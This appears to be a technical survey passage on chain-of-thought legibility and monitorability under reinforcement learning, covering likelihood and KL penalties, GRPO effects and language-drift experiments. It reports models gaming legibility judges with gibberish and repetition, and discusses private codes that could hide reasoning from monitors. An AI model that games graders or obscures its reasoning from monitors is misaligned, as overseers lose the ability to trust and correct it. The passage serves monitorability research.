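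| Outcome | Weak incentive | Medium incentive | Strong incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible, wrong answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Legible, correct answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Illegible, wrong answer | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Illegible, correct answer | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Under the weak incentive, the model kept writing ordinary mathematics but raised its illegibility score somewhat by repeating the last line until it ran out of space. Under the strong incentive, it wrote nonsense that did little to help it find the answer.

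With the medium incentive, the result depended on the judge. The model learned to exploit a simple judge by writing a long stretch of gibberish and then solving the problem in plain English. Roger then had the judge find the lines that looked most like regular mathematics and rate only those. Against this stronger judge, the model produced nearly the same useless text for every problem. It found neither a new exploit nor an effective code, even after ten times as many training steps as it had needed to exploit the simple judge.

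In the runs with useless text, accuracy rose slowly but stayed far below the model's accuracy with legible reasoning. It ended slightly higher than in a version trained to answer without reasoning. Roger could not explain this difference, but it did not grow over time.

The rewards help explain why the model got stuck. Under the medium incentive, fluent reasoning with a correct answer earned 0.5, while pure nonsense with a wrong answer earned 1.5. The model could triple its reward by giving up on the mathematics, but to earn more, it then had to discover a working code starting from nonsense. The weak incentive removed that shortcut by giving no reward for wrong answers. The model had to move away from English gradually while still answering correctly, and it did not get far.

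Roger advises taking these negative results "with a big grain of salt". The model was weak, the training was small-scale by industry standards, and Roger did not search thoroughly for settings that worked well against the stronger judge. One commenter predicted that a model with 1.5 billion parameters is one to three orders of magnitude too small to develop reasoning that is both illegible and useful. That would put the threshold between 15 billion and 1.5 trillion parameters, a range that includes many current models.

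Ordinary RLVR also differs from the experiment in that it does not reward strange text. Drift can accumulate through small changes that each leave accuracy intact, without any search for a code. Roger's result therefore does not show that larger models will stay legible, but it does suggest that a code as useful as English is hard to find. This fits the finding in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that QwQ's less legible attempts at a question were no more accurate than its clearer ones.

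### When outcome rewards help

Outcome rewards can also make reasoning more useful to a reader, at least for a while. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju) tracked two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, through 800 steps of GRPO with rewards only for accuracy and format. Most of the tests measured how well a monitor could use the chain of thought to detect the influence of hints planted in the questions.

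The next table gives the average change in the monitorability score, which runs from 0 to 1. The early gain is the largest improvement over the starting model in the first 300 steps, and the late gain is any further change from that peak.

| Training data | Early gain | Late gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
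| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gain is measured at the best checkpoint, so random variation will inflate it somewhat, but the differences between datasets are still informative. Training on instructions with strict, checkable constraints helped most, and it also helped when Xiong and colleagues added it after 600 steps of training on other data. Training Qwen3-4B on science made it slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on code.

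Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to sharpening. As training concentrates the model's output on fewer patterns of reasoning, the text becomes more predictable and apparently easier to monitor. They also found that the more monitorable checkpoints attended more to the prompt, but attended less to the reasoning when producing the answer. They warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability", in which the reasoning mentions the right things but the answer does not depend on it.

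In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested that dependence by training Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on each of 40 tasks. To see whether the model used its reasoning, they cut the chain of thought short at successive points and checked whether the probability of the model's answer changed. To see whether the reasoning was sufficient for a reader, they removed any explicit statement of the answer, gave GPT-4o-mini the rest and asked it for an answer, once with the original question and once without. If the two answers matched, the reasoning was clear enough to stand alone.

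The model's use of its reasoning declined on 19 of the tasks, and the sufficiency of that reasoning declined on 17. In a matrix-manipulation task, for example, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well as training it with reasoning. The reward had improved the answers without encouraging useful reasoning steps. A small amount of SFT on good reasoning before RLVR raised both measures, and they kept rising during RLVR.

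Both properties improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. In a geometry task, the model learned to write out slopes, line equations and the final intersection. Such large gains suggest that the model learned something new, but this does not contradict the idea that new tasks cause drift, because the two studies measure different things. A model that has to compute an answer in writing may include every step a capable reader needs and still phrase those steps oddly. Outcome rewards can preserve the content of the reasoning when the model depends on it, but they do not specify the wording.

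*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that a transformer can learn to reason on a task where only the final token affects the reward, but only with suitable training data. The model sees two separate chains of linked points and must find the end of the chain that contains a given point.

The difficulty of the training problems seems to affect monitorability. When Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model on mathematics problems that it solved at most half the time, its average monitorability was 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easier problems. They suggest that correct answers were too rare for training to sharpen the model's reasoning. Raising the response limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens also lowered monitorability, from 0.36 to 0.29, though accuracy improved slightly. Developers who want more capable models have reason to use harder problems and longer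 responses, so they may see less of the early benefit than these small experiments suggest.

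## How a chain of thought is scored against the pre-RL model

A likelihood penalty lets the wording of a chain of thought affect the reward directly. People have suggested it in online discussions, usually by proposing to add a base model's perplexity on the reasoning to the training loss. No published trial seems to have tested exactly this penalty on a reasoning model, although many training runs use the KL penalty, which contains it. Most claims about how the likelihood penalty would behave are therefore derived from its formula, and the numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.

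### One scoring step

Suppose the policy π is training on a question x. Scoring one attempt takes five steps:

1. The policy writes a chain of thought z and an answer y, and an automatic check gives the answer a task reward R of 1 or 0.
2. The training system feeds x and z to the frozen model p0.
3. The system records the log-probability that p0 gives to each token of z.
4. The system combines these log-probabilities into a single score S(z), for example by adding them up.
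5. It multiplies the score by a weight λ (lambda) and adds the result to the task reward.

total reward = R(x, y) + λ · S(z)

Log-probabilities are never positive, so the extra term can only reduce the reward. Scoring a text is much faster than writing one, because the frozen model can process all the tokens in a single pass. The main added requirement is memory for a second model. A run with a KL penalty towards the pre-RL model already computes these log-probabilities, so its developers could log the score to watch for drift, without training on it and with little extra computation.

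The weight λ determines how much familiar wording counts relative to correctness. If S is the sum of the log-probabilities and λ is 0.01, a correct answer adds as much to the reward as a 100-unit increase in S. Stranger reasoning that lowers S by 20 units therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points.

### Sum, mean or floor

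The choice in step 4 matters a great deal. The table compares three ways of combining the log-probabilities on three invented chains of thought.

| Chain of thought | Log-probabilities | Sum | Mean per token | Tokens below −8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 tokens at −0.5 | −20 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Compressed | 8 tokens at −3 | −24 | −3 | 0 |
| Bland with gibberish | 96 tokens at −0.2, 4 at −12 | −67.2 | −0.67 | 4 |

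A log-probability of −0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61%, −3 to about 5%, and −12 to about 1 in 160,000.

The sum ranks the text with gibberish last, as a reader probably would, but it also penalizes length. An ordinary chain of thought of 400 tokens would score −200, three times as bad as the text with gibberish. At λ = 0.01, a clear proof of 10,000 tokens would lose 50 points of reward for an answer that earns 1 point. An empty chain of thought would get the best possible score, zero. Since OpenAI attributes most of GPT-6 Astra's loss of monitorability to short reasoning that omits evidence, a penalty that encourages shorter reasoning could easily do more harm than good.

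Averaging over tokens removes the penalty for length, but it also lets bland text offset gibberish. A chain of thought with four nonsense tokens and 96 bland ones scores almost as well as an ordinary one. If the policy adds another 100 bland tokens, the mean rises to −0.44, which beats the ordinary chain of thought. The compressed text scores far worse than either, although most readers could probably follow it.

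As a compromise, *ReasonXL* (2026), which trains models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish and French, divides one of its penalties by the square root of the number of tokens and caps the result at 1. Dividing the sums above by the square root of the length gives −3.2 for the ordinary text, −6.7 for the text with gibberish and −8.5 for the compressed text. The penalty then doubles when text of the same quality is four times as long. The cap keeps the penalty on a long proof from exceeding the reward for a correct answer, but once a chain of thought reaches the cap, further gibberish adds no penalty.

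A floor penalizes only tokens whose log-probability falls below a set value. A floor of −8, or about 1 in 3,000, penalizes the four gibberish tokens and nothing else in the table. It also allows a good deal of normal unpredictability. For example, if the frozen model assigns equal probability to a thousand three-digit numbers, the right one scores −6.9 and passes. But a passage of 20 strange tokens at −7 each would also pass, and an unusual surname or an unexpected but correct step might be penalized. The mean and the floor catch different faults, so a developer might reasonably use both.

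### The likelihood penalty inside the KL penalty

The KL penalty subtracts β · KL(π ‖ p0) from the reward, where β (beta) is its weight. For a given question, the divergence is an average over the chains of thought that the policy writes:

KL(π ‖ p0) = average of [log π(z) − log p0(z)]

Separating the two terms gives:

KL(π ‖ p0) = [average of −log p0(z)] − [average of −log π(z)] = cross-entropy − entropy

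The cross-entropy is high when the policy writes text that the pre-RL model finds improbable. The entropy is high when the policy's own text is varied. Putting this into the objective gives:

average R − β · KL = average R + β · (average of log p0(z)) + β · entropy

The middle term is a likelihood penalty that uses the sum, so a KL penalty is a likelihood penalty plus an equally weighted reward for variety.

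The difference also appears at the level of single tokens. *Preliminary investigation* (2026), by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a KL penalty acts on average like an extra reward for each token, including the tokens of the reasoning. In its simplest form, that reward is β · (log p0 − log π). Suppose both models give a rare word a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the policy happens to write it. The KL term is zero, while the likelihood score is −6.9. If training then raises the policy's probability for the word to 0.9, the likelihood score for writing it is still −6.9, but the KL term falls to −6.8 times β. The likelihood score therefore penalizes a rare word even if the policy uses it no more often than before, while the KL term depends on how far the policy's probability for the word has moved.

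The direction of the divergence also matters. Sullivan and Koller's measure of language drift averages over what people write, whereas the KL penalty averages over what the policy writes. Suppose a policy writes ordinary text in the usual proportions 99% of the time, and otherwise writes one string of gibberish with a log-likelihood of −500 under human language. The drift by their definition is 0.01, because ordinary text is almost as likely under the policy as under human language. The divergence in the KL penalty's direction is about 4.9.

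If the pre-RL model uses two equally clear methods equally often and the trained policy always uses one of them, the policy's drift is infinite by Sullivan and Koller's definition. The KL penalty measures divergence in the other direction, which gives only 0.69 nats. That direction matches legibility better, because strange text troubles a reader and a missing alternative solution does not.

Developers of reasoning models often dropped this kind of penalty to help the models learn, according to *Lecture 10* of RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning for language models. Regularisation is returning with models that use tools, but it limits drift from the distribution that generated the training samples, so it keeps the policy close to its own recent behaviour rather than to the pre-RL model. UK AISI adds that most open pipelines for frontier models, such as DeepSeek's and Kimi's,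 include a KL-style penalty, while the practice of closed developers is not public.

Even a small weight can have an effect. In UK AISI's runs, β was 0.02 and the KL term made up roughly 2–3% of the total loss. UK AISI cites a 2025 study by Vassoyan and colleagues in which a contribution as low as 1% limited a model's exploration.

### The policies that each penalty favours

The reward for variety changes which policy is best. Let R(z) be the average task reward after a chain of thought z. With a KL penalty, the best possible policy is:

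π*(z) proportional to p0(z) · exp(R(z)/β)

The objective equals a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

With the likelihood term alone, the objective is the average of R(z) + λ log p0(z) over the chains of thought z that the policy writes. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so the best policy always writes the chain of thought with the highest value, unless there is an exact tie.

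Suppose only four chains of thought are possible for a question. The last four columns give the share of each under the best policy.

| Chain of thought | R | p0 | KL, β = 0.5 | Likelihood, λ = 0.5 | KL, β = 2 | Likelihood, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland guess | 0 | 50% | 12% | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| Clear, method A | 1 | 30% | 53% | 100% | 37% | 0% |
| Clear, method B | 1 | 19% | 33% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
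| Garbled but correct | 1 | 1% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The KL penalty keeps chains of thought that earn the same reward in the same proportions as in the pre-RL model. Method A was 30 times as common as the garbled text before training, and it is still 30 times as common after training at either weight. Training therefore pushes the policy towards strange wording only if that wording earns more reward.

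The likelihood penalty eliminates both the garbled text and method B. Once λ exceeds about 1.96, the bland guess also scores higher than any correct solution. The log-likelihoods of real chains of thought have magnitudes in the tens, hundreds or thousands, so this would happen at far smaller values of λ than in this toy example. Training also stops well before reaching an optimum, so a real policy would probably lose variety gradually rather than collapse onto one text.

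The most likely text is often very different from typical text. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a mean log-probability of −0.51 per toss. A typical sequence has about 40 tails and a mean of −0.67. A policy rewarded for likelihood would therefore learn to produce only heads.

Stock phrases and repetition raise a text's mean log-probability per token, because a sentence that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. Suppose a policy writes 40 tokens of ordinary text with a mean of −0.5, then adds 160 tokens of repetition at −0.01 each. The mean improves to −0.11, although the sum gets slightly worse, from −20 to −21.6. A policy rewarded for its mean therefore has a strong incentive to repeat itself. The model in *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* similarly repeated its last line to influence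 a judge, although there the reward was for illegible text.

An entropy bonus would counteract the collapse, and if it has the same weight as the likelihood penalty, the two together are a KL penalty again. Too large a bonus pushes the policy towards noise. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a research project that deliberately tried to produce illegible reasoning, the small models wrote more and more strange tokens when the researchers combined an entropy bonus with a high sampling temperature.

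Alternatively, a developer could penalize only chains of thought that score below ordinary text. The developer would have the pre-RL model answer similar questions and use the mean log-probability of those answers as the threshold. Text blander than usual would score above the threshold but earn no extra reward. If the threshold were −0.5, the penalty would be zero for the ordinary text in the earlier table, 0.17λ for the text with gibberish and 2.5λ for the compressed text.

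### A trap in GRPO

Group normalisation can also turn small differences in log-probability into large differences in advantage. Suppose all four answers to a question are correct, and their chains of thought have mean log-probabilities of −0.50, −0.52, −0.55 and −0.60. A reader would probably find them equally clear. With λ = 0.1, the total rewards are 0.950, 0.948, 0.945 and 0.940. GRPO turns these into advantages of about 1.13, 0.60, −0.20 and −1.53.

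If the developer cuts λ to 0.001, the differences between the rewards become a hundred times smaller. So does the standard deviation by which GRPO divides them, so the weight cancels out and the advantages stay the same. (With the sample standard deviation, the advantages are 0.98, 0.52, −0.17 and −1.32, whatever the weight.) Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this keeps the weight from cancelling out only if λ is so small that the differences in reward are comparable to the constant.

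The policy would have learned nothing from this group without the penalty. The penalty makes the update favour the most predictable of the four correct answers as strongly as a normal update favours a correct answer over a wrong one. The same thing happens when all four answers are wrong, so the policy also learns to give wrong answers in more predictable language.

In a group with two correct and two wrong answers, the penalty barely affects the advantages. If the correct answers score −0.50 and −0.60 and the wrong ones −0.52 and −0.55, then with λ = 0.1 the correct answers get advantages of 1.01 and 0.99, and the wrong ones both get about −1.00. The penalty's strength in practice therefore depends less on λ than on how many questions the policy always gets right or always gets wrong. As the policy masters its training questions, more groups are entirely correct, so the pressure towards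 bland text grows.

The simplest remedy is to skip the division. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) uses RLOO for most of its comparisons. This algorithm subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group and does not rescale. With λ = 0.1, the four correct answers above get advantages of 0.006, 0.003, −0.001 and −0.008. A correct answer in the mixed group gets about 0.67, so the penalty's effect stays small, in proportion to its weight.

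A developer who wants to keep GRPO could normalise the task rewards before adding the penalty. A floor would also solve this case, because none of the four texts would fall below it, so all the rewards would be equal.

Another way to reduce uniform groups is to filter the questions before each round of training. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, train models to reason in the language of the question, and they keep only questions that the current model answers correctly on some attempts but not all. This removes most uniform groups at the start of a round, but more can appear as the policy improves.

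### Adding, multiplying or gating

A developer can also multiply the task reward by a factor based on wording, instead of adding a wording score to it. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty on words such as "wait" and "hmm", which had leaked into answers that were supposed to be direct. The penalty multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks in three steps as these words become more frequent.

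A likelihood score could work the same way. Wrong answers would all keep a reward of zero, so the policy could not earn reward for a wrong answer by writing it fluently, and a group of four wrong answers would provide no training signal. Texts with nearly the same score would also get exactly the same reward if they fell on the same step. If a group's correct answers fell on both sides of a step, the normalisation problem would still occur in full.

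Zhang and colleagues give a reward of −1 to any response that has the wrong format or contains text in the wrong language. Only responses that pass this check can get a reward for correctness. Wrong answers that pass get 0, so a correct answer that fails the check scores lower than a wrong answer that passes. That may be acceptable for a language check that is rarely wrong. It would be riskier with a likelihood score, which can be low for an unusual but valid argument as well as for gibberish.

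The score can also be applied in either the reward or the training loss. In the reward, it affects the advantage of the whole text, so the four gibberish tokens in the 100-token text would lower the advantage of every token in it. A KL term in the loss acts on individual tokens and avoids the group normalisation. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* found slightly higher accuracy with the KL term in both the reward and the loss than with it in the loss alone.

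A likelihood term is harder to move into the loss. Once the policy has written a token, log p0 of that token does not depend on the policy's weights, so adding it to the loss contributes no gradient. A working version would sum the policy's probability times log p0 over every possible next token at each position. Its gradient shifts probability away from tokens that are unlikely under the frozen model. This gives precise feedback about each token but ignores how that token affects the rest of the text.

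### Which model and which tokens

If RL starts from a fine-tuned checkpoint, scoring with that checkpoint has a clear advantage over scoring with the base model. The policy and the frozen model are identical at first, so the KL divergence between them starts at zero and the policy's usual wording scores normally. A base model would penalise some of the policy's habits from the first step, including any that fine-tuning introduced on purpose.

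The Mellum2 developers exempted reasoning in thinking mode from their penalty because words like "wait" belong there, but a score from a base model would have no such exemption.

A fine-tuned checkpoint inherits the faults of its training data, so if it was trained on traces with garbled passages, it may assign similar passages a fairly high probability. A base model avoids this if its training data contained few such traces. But that data also included code, tables and many languages, so the base model may assign a higher probability to abrupt switches between them than the fine-tuned checkpoint would.

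Scoring against several frozen models might reduce the dependence on any one of them. When Sullivan and Koller needed a substitute for human language, they averaged results from three instruction-tuned models. They argued that each model had probably drifted somewhat, but that all three were very unlikely to have drifted in the same way. The same argument could apply to scoring, but models from different families split text into different tokens, so a developer would have to compare scores per character or per word.

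The model used for scoring also has to stay fixed throughout training. Zhang and colleagues reset their reference model to the latest policy at the start of each round, so their KL penalty limits how far the policy moves within a round but not its total movement over several rounds. If the reference for a likelihood penalty were updated this way, the penalty would gradually stop penalizing the drift it was supposed to prevent.

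Developers also have to decide whether to score only the reasoning or the answer as well. Scoring the answer can penalise the improvement that RL is meant to produce. If the pre-RL model gives the correct answer to a hard problem a probability of 1 in 1,000, writing that answer lowers the total log-likelihood by 6.9.

Scoring only the reasoning creates a different loophole, because the policy can write a little bland text between the reasoning tags and do its actual reasoning in the answer. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reported similar behavior under a length limit, where a model tended to plan its calculations inside the tags and carry them out afterwards. A reader can still see those calculations, but the penalty doesn't cover them. ReasonXL faces a similar choice in its language reward and scores the two parts separately, with a weight of 0.6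 for the reasoning and 0.4 for the rest of the output.

### Strange text can make more strange text likely

The frozen model scores each token based on everything before it. This is useful in ordinary prose because a variable name or technical term may be hard to predict when it first appears but is easy to predict afterwards, and the policy should not be penalized repeatedly for using it.

The same adaptation should make a long run of strange text score progressively better as it continues. Suppose the policy writes "disclaim overshadow overshadow disclaim overshadow" in the middle of a calculation. The frozen model might give the five words log-probabilities of −12, −10, −3, −2 and −1.5. Only the first two fall below a floor of −8. If the policy continues in this style for another 95 words at −1.5 each, the mean for the whole passage is −1.71, much better than the mean for the compressed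 but understandable text in the earlier table.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that garbled reasoning usually comes late, after a clear beginning. By then, the frozen pre-RL model may have thousands of tokens of increasingly odd context, which would raise the probability it assigns to more odd text. The size of this effect has to be measured, and it probably depends on the kind of garbling. Repeated words should quickly become easy to predict, while random fragments from different languages might stay improbable throughout.

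In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, small models trained at a high temperature inserted tokens such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" into otherwise coherent reasoning, and several of the same tokens appeared in separate runs. The project proposes measuring how probable these tokens are under the base model, which would help to settle whether a probability floor would catch them. The floor would catch them every time if they remained improbable at each appearance, but only the first few times if their probability rose quickly with repetition.

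A developer can limit how much the frozen model adapts to strange text by scoring each passage with only the question and a short stretch of the preceding reasoning as context. Shortening the context also removes definitions and intermediate results that make legitimate steps predictable, so it would produce more false alarms. The developer could choose the length by testing different lengths on chains of thought that people had already rated for legibility.

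### Rewards for the likelihood of the answer

Several methods with similar names also use the likelihood of a text as a reward, but they score the answer instead of the reasoning.

| Method | Text it scores | Scoring model | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood penalty | The chain of thought | Frozen pre-RL model | Familiar wording |
| Kwiatkowski and colleagues | The reference answer, given the chain of thought | The policy | Reasoning that makes the reference answer likely |
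| Anwar and colleagues | The policy's own output, given the chain of thought | The policy | Reasoning that the output depends on |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues want to train models on questions whose answers are too long or too varied to check automatically. After the policy writes its chain of thought, they compute the log-probability that the policy assigns to a known good answer given that chain of thought. They use this value as the reward, so the policy does not need to write an answer.

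Rewarding the likelihood of the answer does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. Suppose the policy is asked for 17 × 24 and gives the correct answer, 408, a probability of 0.9 after garbled reasoning and 0.02 after clear reasoning with an addition error. If the reward is the log-probability of the answer, the garbled text gets −0.11 and the clear text gets −3.91. A penalty for reasoning that is unlikely under the pre-RL model would rank the clear text higher.

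Kwiatkowski and colleagues compare rewards based on the sum of the answer's token log-probabilities with rewards based on their mean, and they also test methods that use plain probabilities. One of these, VeriFree, uses the probability of the entire reference answer. For a long answer, that probability might rise from one in a billion to one in a million, which barely changes the reward. Its logarithm would rise from −20.7 to −13.8, which gives the policy a useful signal. They found that only log-probability rewards worked well for both short and long answers.

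Kwiatkowski and colleagues also report that log-probability rewards lead to much better perplexity than ordinary RL. They measured perplexity on the reference answer, so this result doesn't show that the reasoning became more natural. The chains of thought became shorter at first in every setting, and they stayed very short for long answers that had no automatic check.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, use likelihood to strengthen the connection between a chain of thought and the output that follows it. They take the log-probability of the policy's output given its own chain of thought and subtract the log of the output's average probability across all 16 chains of thought that the policy wrote for the same question. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 on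 average, the difference is ln 4, or 1.39. If every chain of thought makes the output equally likely, the difference is zero. They divide the difference by the output's length, so that longer outputs do not get larger rewards, and cap the reward.

This reward addresses a weakness of the likelihood penalty, which cannot distinguish relevant reasoning from fluent filler. However, it would also give a very high score to a private code that determined the output. Anwar and colleagues prove that a chain of thought must be connected to the output to help a monitor, but that this connection is not sufficient. They report that legibility stayed close to its maximum in their experiments. Their reward has no term for wording, so the policy presumably kept the readable style it started with. In a longer run that put more pressure on that style, a developer might want to use both this reward and the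 likelihood penalty.

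## Experiments on holding text close to a pre-trained model

Researchers used language models to keep trained agents' text readable well before RLVR. In the late 2010s, several groups taught agents human language and then used reinforcement learning to improve them at a task, but the language often deteriorated. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) cites a 2017 study by Lewis and colleagues in which negotiating agents soon stopped using ordinary language when trained on an external reward.

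### A translation game

Lee, Cho and Kiela used a translation game to measure the drift. One model translates a French image caption into English, and a second translates that English into German. The first model's reward is the log-probability that the second assigns to the correct German sentence. The English affects the reward only through the German, much as a chain of thought under RLVR affects the reward only through the answer. In the game, however, one model writes the English and another reads it, whereas a reasoning model reads its own text.

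The table gives their results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. The RL results are averages over three runs.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| RL on the German alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With a language-model reward | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With language-model and image rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training on the task reward alone improved the German but cut the English score by more than half. For a caption about an old man looking at a table, the first model left out "man" and ended its message by repeating the word "table" six times in a row. The second model still wrote the German for "an older man".

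To counter this, Lee and colleagues added the log-likelihood of the English message to the reward. This is a likelihood penalty that uses the sum, but the scoring model was a separate language model trained on Wikipedia text rather than a frozen copy of the translator. With that scoring model, the penalty recovered about 9 of the 15 lost points. Scoring models trained on image captions recovered 12 or 13, and one trained on both captions and Wikipedia recovered 11. Training on text similar to the task's seems to have mattered more than the amount of training data.

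They also limited each message to the length of the French sentence, because the first model otherwise kept repeating tokens. Performance got worse when they gave the language-model reward word by word. They suspect that the model learned too much from this frequent signal and too little from the task reward, which came only at the end of a message.

The likelihood reward made the English blander, as its formula would suggest. On one test set the translator used 3,819 different tokens, down from 4,657 before RL. It also overused quotation marks, which are common in language-modelling data but rare in captions. When trained with only the language-model reward, the translator wrote slightly more probable messages than when trained with the image reward as well, but they matched the human translations less closely.

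The image reward encouraged accurate English by favouring messages that another model could match to the right picture. Without it, words could acquire new meanings. One model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human translation had "child", although no training data connected the two words. Lee and colleagues saw such swaps mainly without the language-model reward, less often with it alone, and never with both rewards. They illustrate the problem with an invented message, "democracy is a political system", which is good English even if two agents use it to mean two elephants and a lion.

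### A picture game with human listeners

BLEU cannot show whether a person would understand the text. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman tested human understanding directly in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020). A speaker model described one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener had to pick the right one from the description. The speaker began as an ordinary captioning model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it when a listener model, trained at the same time, chose correctly.

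They collected 400 human choices for each speaker. The table shows the results for pairs of similar pictures, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last column is the average log-probability of a message under a general language model.

| Speaker | Listener model correct | People correct | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no RL | 77% | 78% | −8.6 |
| RL without a KL penalty | 82% | 62% | −442.0 |
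| RL with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.8 |
| Frozen captioning model, RL selects a caption | 83% | 86% | −10.0 |

Without the KL penalty, the speaker wrote messages such as "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated many times. The penalty made the text almost as probable as it was before RL, but restored less than half of the accuracy people had lost. That 7-point gain is only about two standard errors, so its true size is uncertain. In one message, the penalised speaker wrote "mike is sitting on the tent", which is grammatical but misdescribes the picture.

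The speaker in the last row did best with human listeners. It drew 20 captions from the frozen model and learned only which one to send, so every message was something the original model might have written. This method would be hard to apply to long reasoning, because training could not produce a solution that never appears among the samples. Lazaridou and colleagues expect it to work poorly when a general-purpose model's samples don't suit the task.

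In a further test, the speaker could send only captions that people had written for the target picture, but this did not fully prevent private meanings. When RL updated only the part that chose the caption, the listener model picked the right picture 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When RL also updated the image-processing parts of both models, the listener model's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The listener model still chose correctly, presumably because the two models had learned to associate the sentence with some other feature of the target. The sentence was ordinary English, so a likelihood score could not have detected the problem.

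### Why reward alone narrows a model's text

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives a general reason for the damage. If one text earns the highest reward, the policy that maximises expected reward produces that text every time. Even a reward that perfectly measured what people want would have this effect. The paper cites reports of less fluent or less varied text after reward training in translation, summarisation, storytelling, dialogue and code generation.

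With a KL penalty, the best policy is the pre-trained model's distribution reweighted by reward, as in the formula in the previous section. Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the pre-trained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They argue that RL with a KL penalty works because it fits the model to a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. They support this by noting that reward maximisation degenerates without the penalty, while other methods that fit a target distribution work well without RL.

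The argument is about variety more than legibility. A model that gives the same clear proof every time has collapsed in their sense, but its proof is still easy to read.

### Rewarding and penalising divergence in small reasoning models

The closest experiments on reasoning models are in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, published in January 2026 by participants in SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research. They used GRPO to train Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output. The training was mostly on school mathematics and used LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. They varied the KL coefficient from −0.1 to 0.1. A positive coefficient penalises divergence from the reference model, and a negative one rewards it.

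If useful private codes were easy to find, rewarding divergence should have encouraged the models to find one. Instead, they often solved the problem in clear English and then added junk. In one problem about a week of after-work activities, the model added up the hours correctly, restated the result several times and then repeated a pair of punctuation marks for hundreds of tokens. When the researchers asked a model what its repeated text meant, it mostly went back over the original problem.

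The researchers suggest that adding junk at the end is the easiest way to diverge because it leaves the working intact. This plausibly explains the first few strange tokens, but repeated text soon becomes predictable, so the hundredth repetition would add little divergence. The long stretches of junk may therefore have another cause, such as a failure to stop.

Sampling temperature had a large effect on legibility. Suppose the most probable next token is 1,000 times as likely as a stray symbol at temperature 1. Sampling at temperature T raises that ratio to the power 1/T, so it becomes 100 at temperature 1.5 and 10 billion at 0.3. At 0.3 the model almost never writes the symbol, so GRPO rarely has a chance to reinforce it. In runs at 0.3, models were often still fully legible after two passes through the training data, even when a coefficient of −0.05 rewarded divergence.

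These runs provide little evidence about the ordinary, positive KL penalty. For runs with that penalty, the researchers plotted accuracy and "controllability", which they measured by telling the model not to use the word "determine" and checking how much less often it used it. Applying the penalty in both the reward and the loss gave lower controllability than applying it in the loss alone. A developer would need readability scores with and without the penalty, but the researchers did not report them.

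### Gibberish at high temperature

High temperatures produced strange text even without a reward for divergence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote more and more odd tokens at temperature 1.5 with a small entropy bonus, while its accuracy held steady or improved. Little or none of this appeared at temperature 1.3, or at 1.5 without the bonus.

On a larger and more varied set of problems, the oddities appeared even without the entropy bonus, and the researchers could not explain why. After training on about 64,000 problems at temperature 1.5, the model still wrote some nonsense when sampled at temperature 1. Another language model, Grok 4 Fast, graded the readability of this text from 0 to 100. In one response about walnut trees, a sentence began "FFFFFF need to find the total number" where the model would normally have written "I".

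The gibberish mostly replaced filler words, and the steps needed for the answer remained in plain English. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to ignore the gibberish, but they did not test whether cutting it off would reduce accuracy. They suggest comparing fine-tuning with and without the gibberish. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports a different result for QwQ, whose accuracy fell sharply when the illegible part of its reasoning was cut off, although that cut also removed legible steps. The fine-tuning comparison would be a fairer test for QwQ too.

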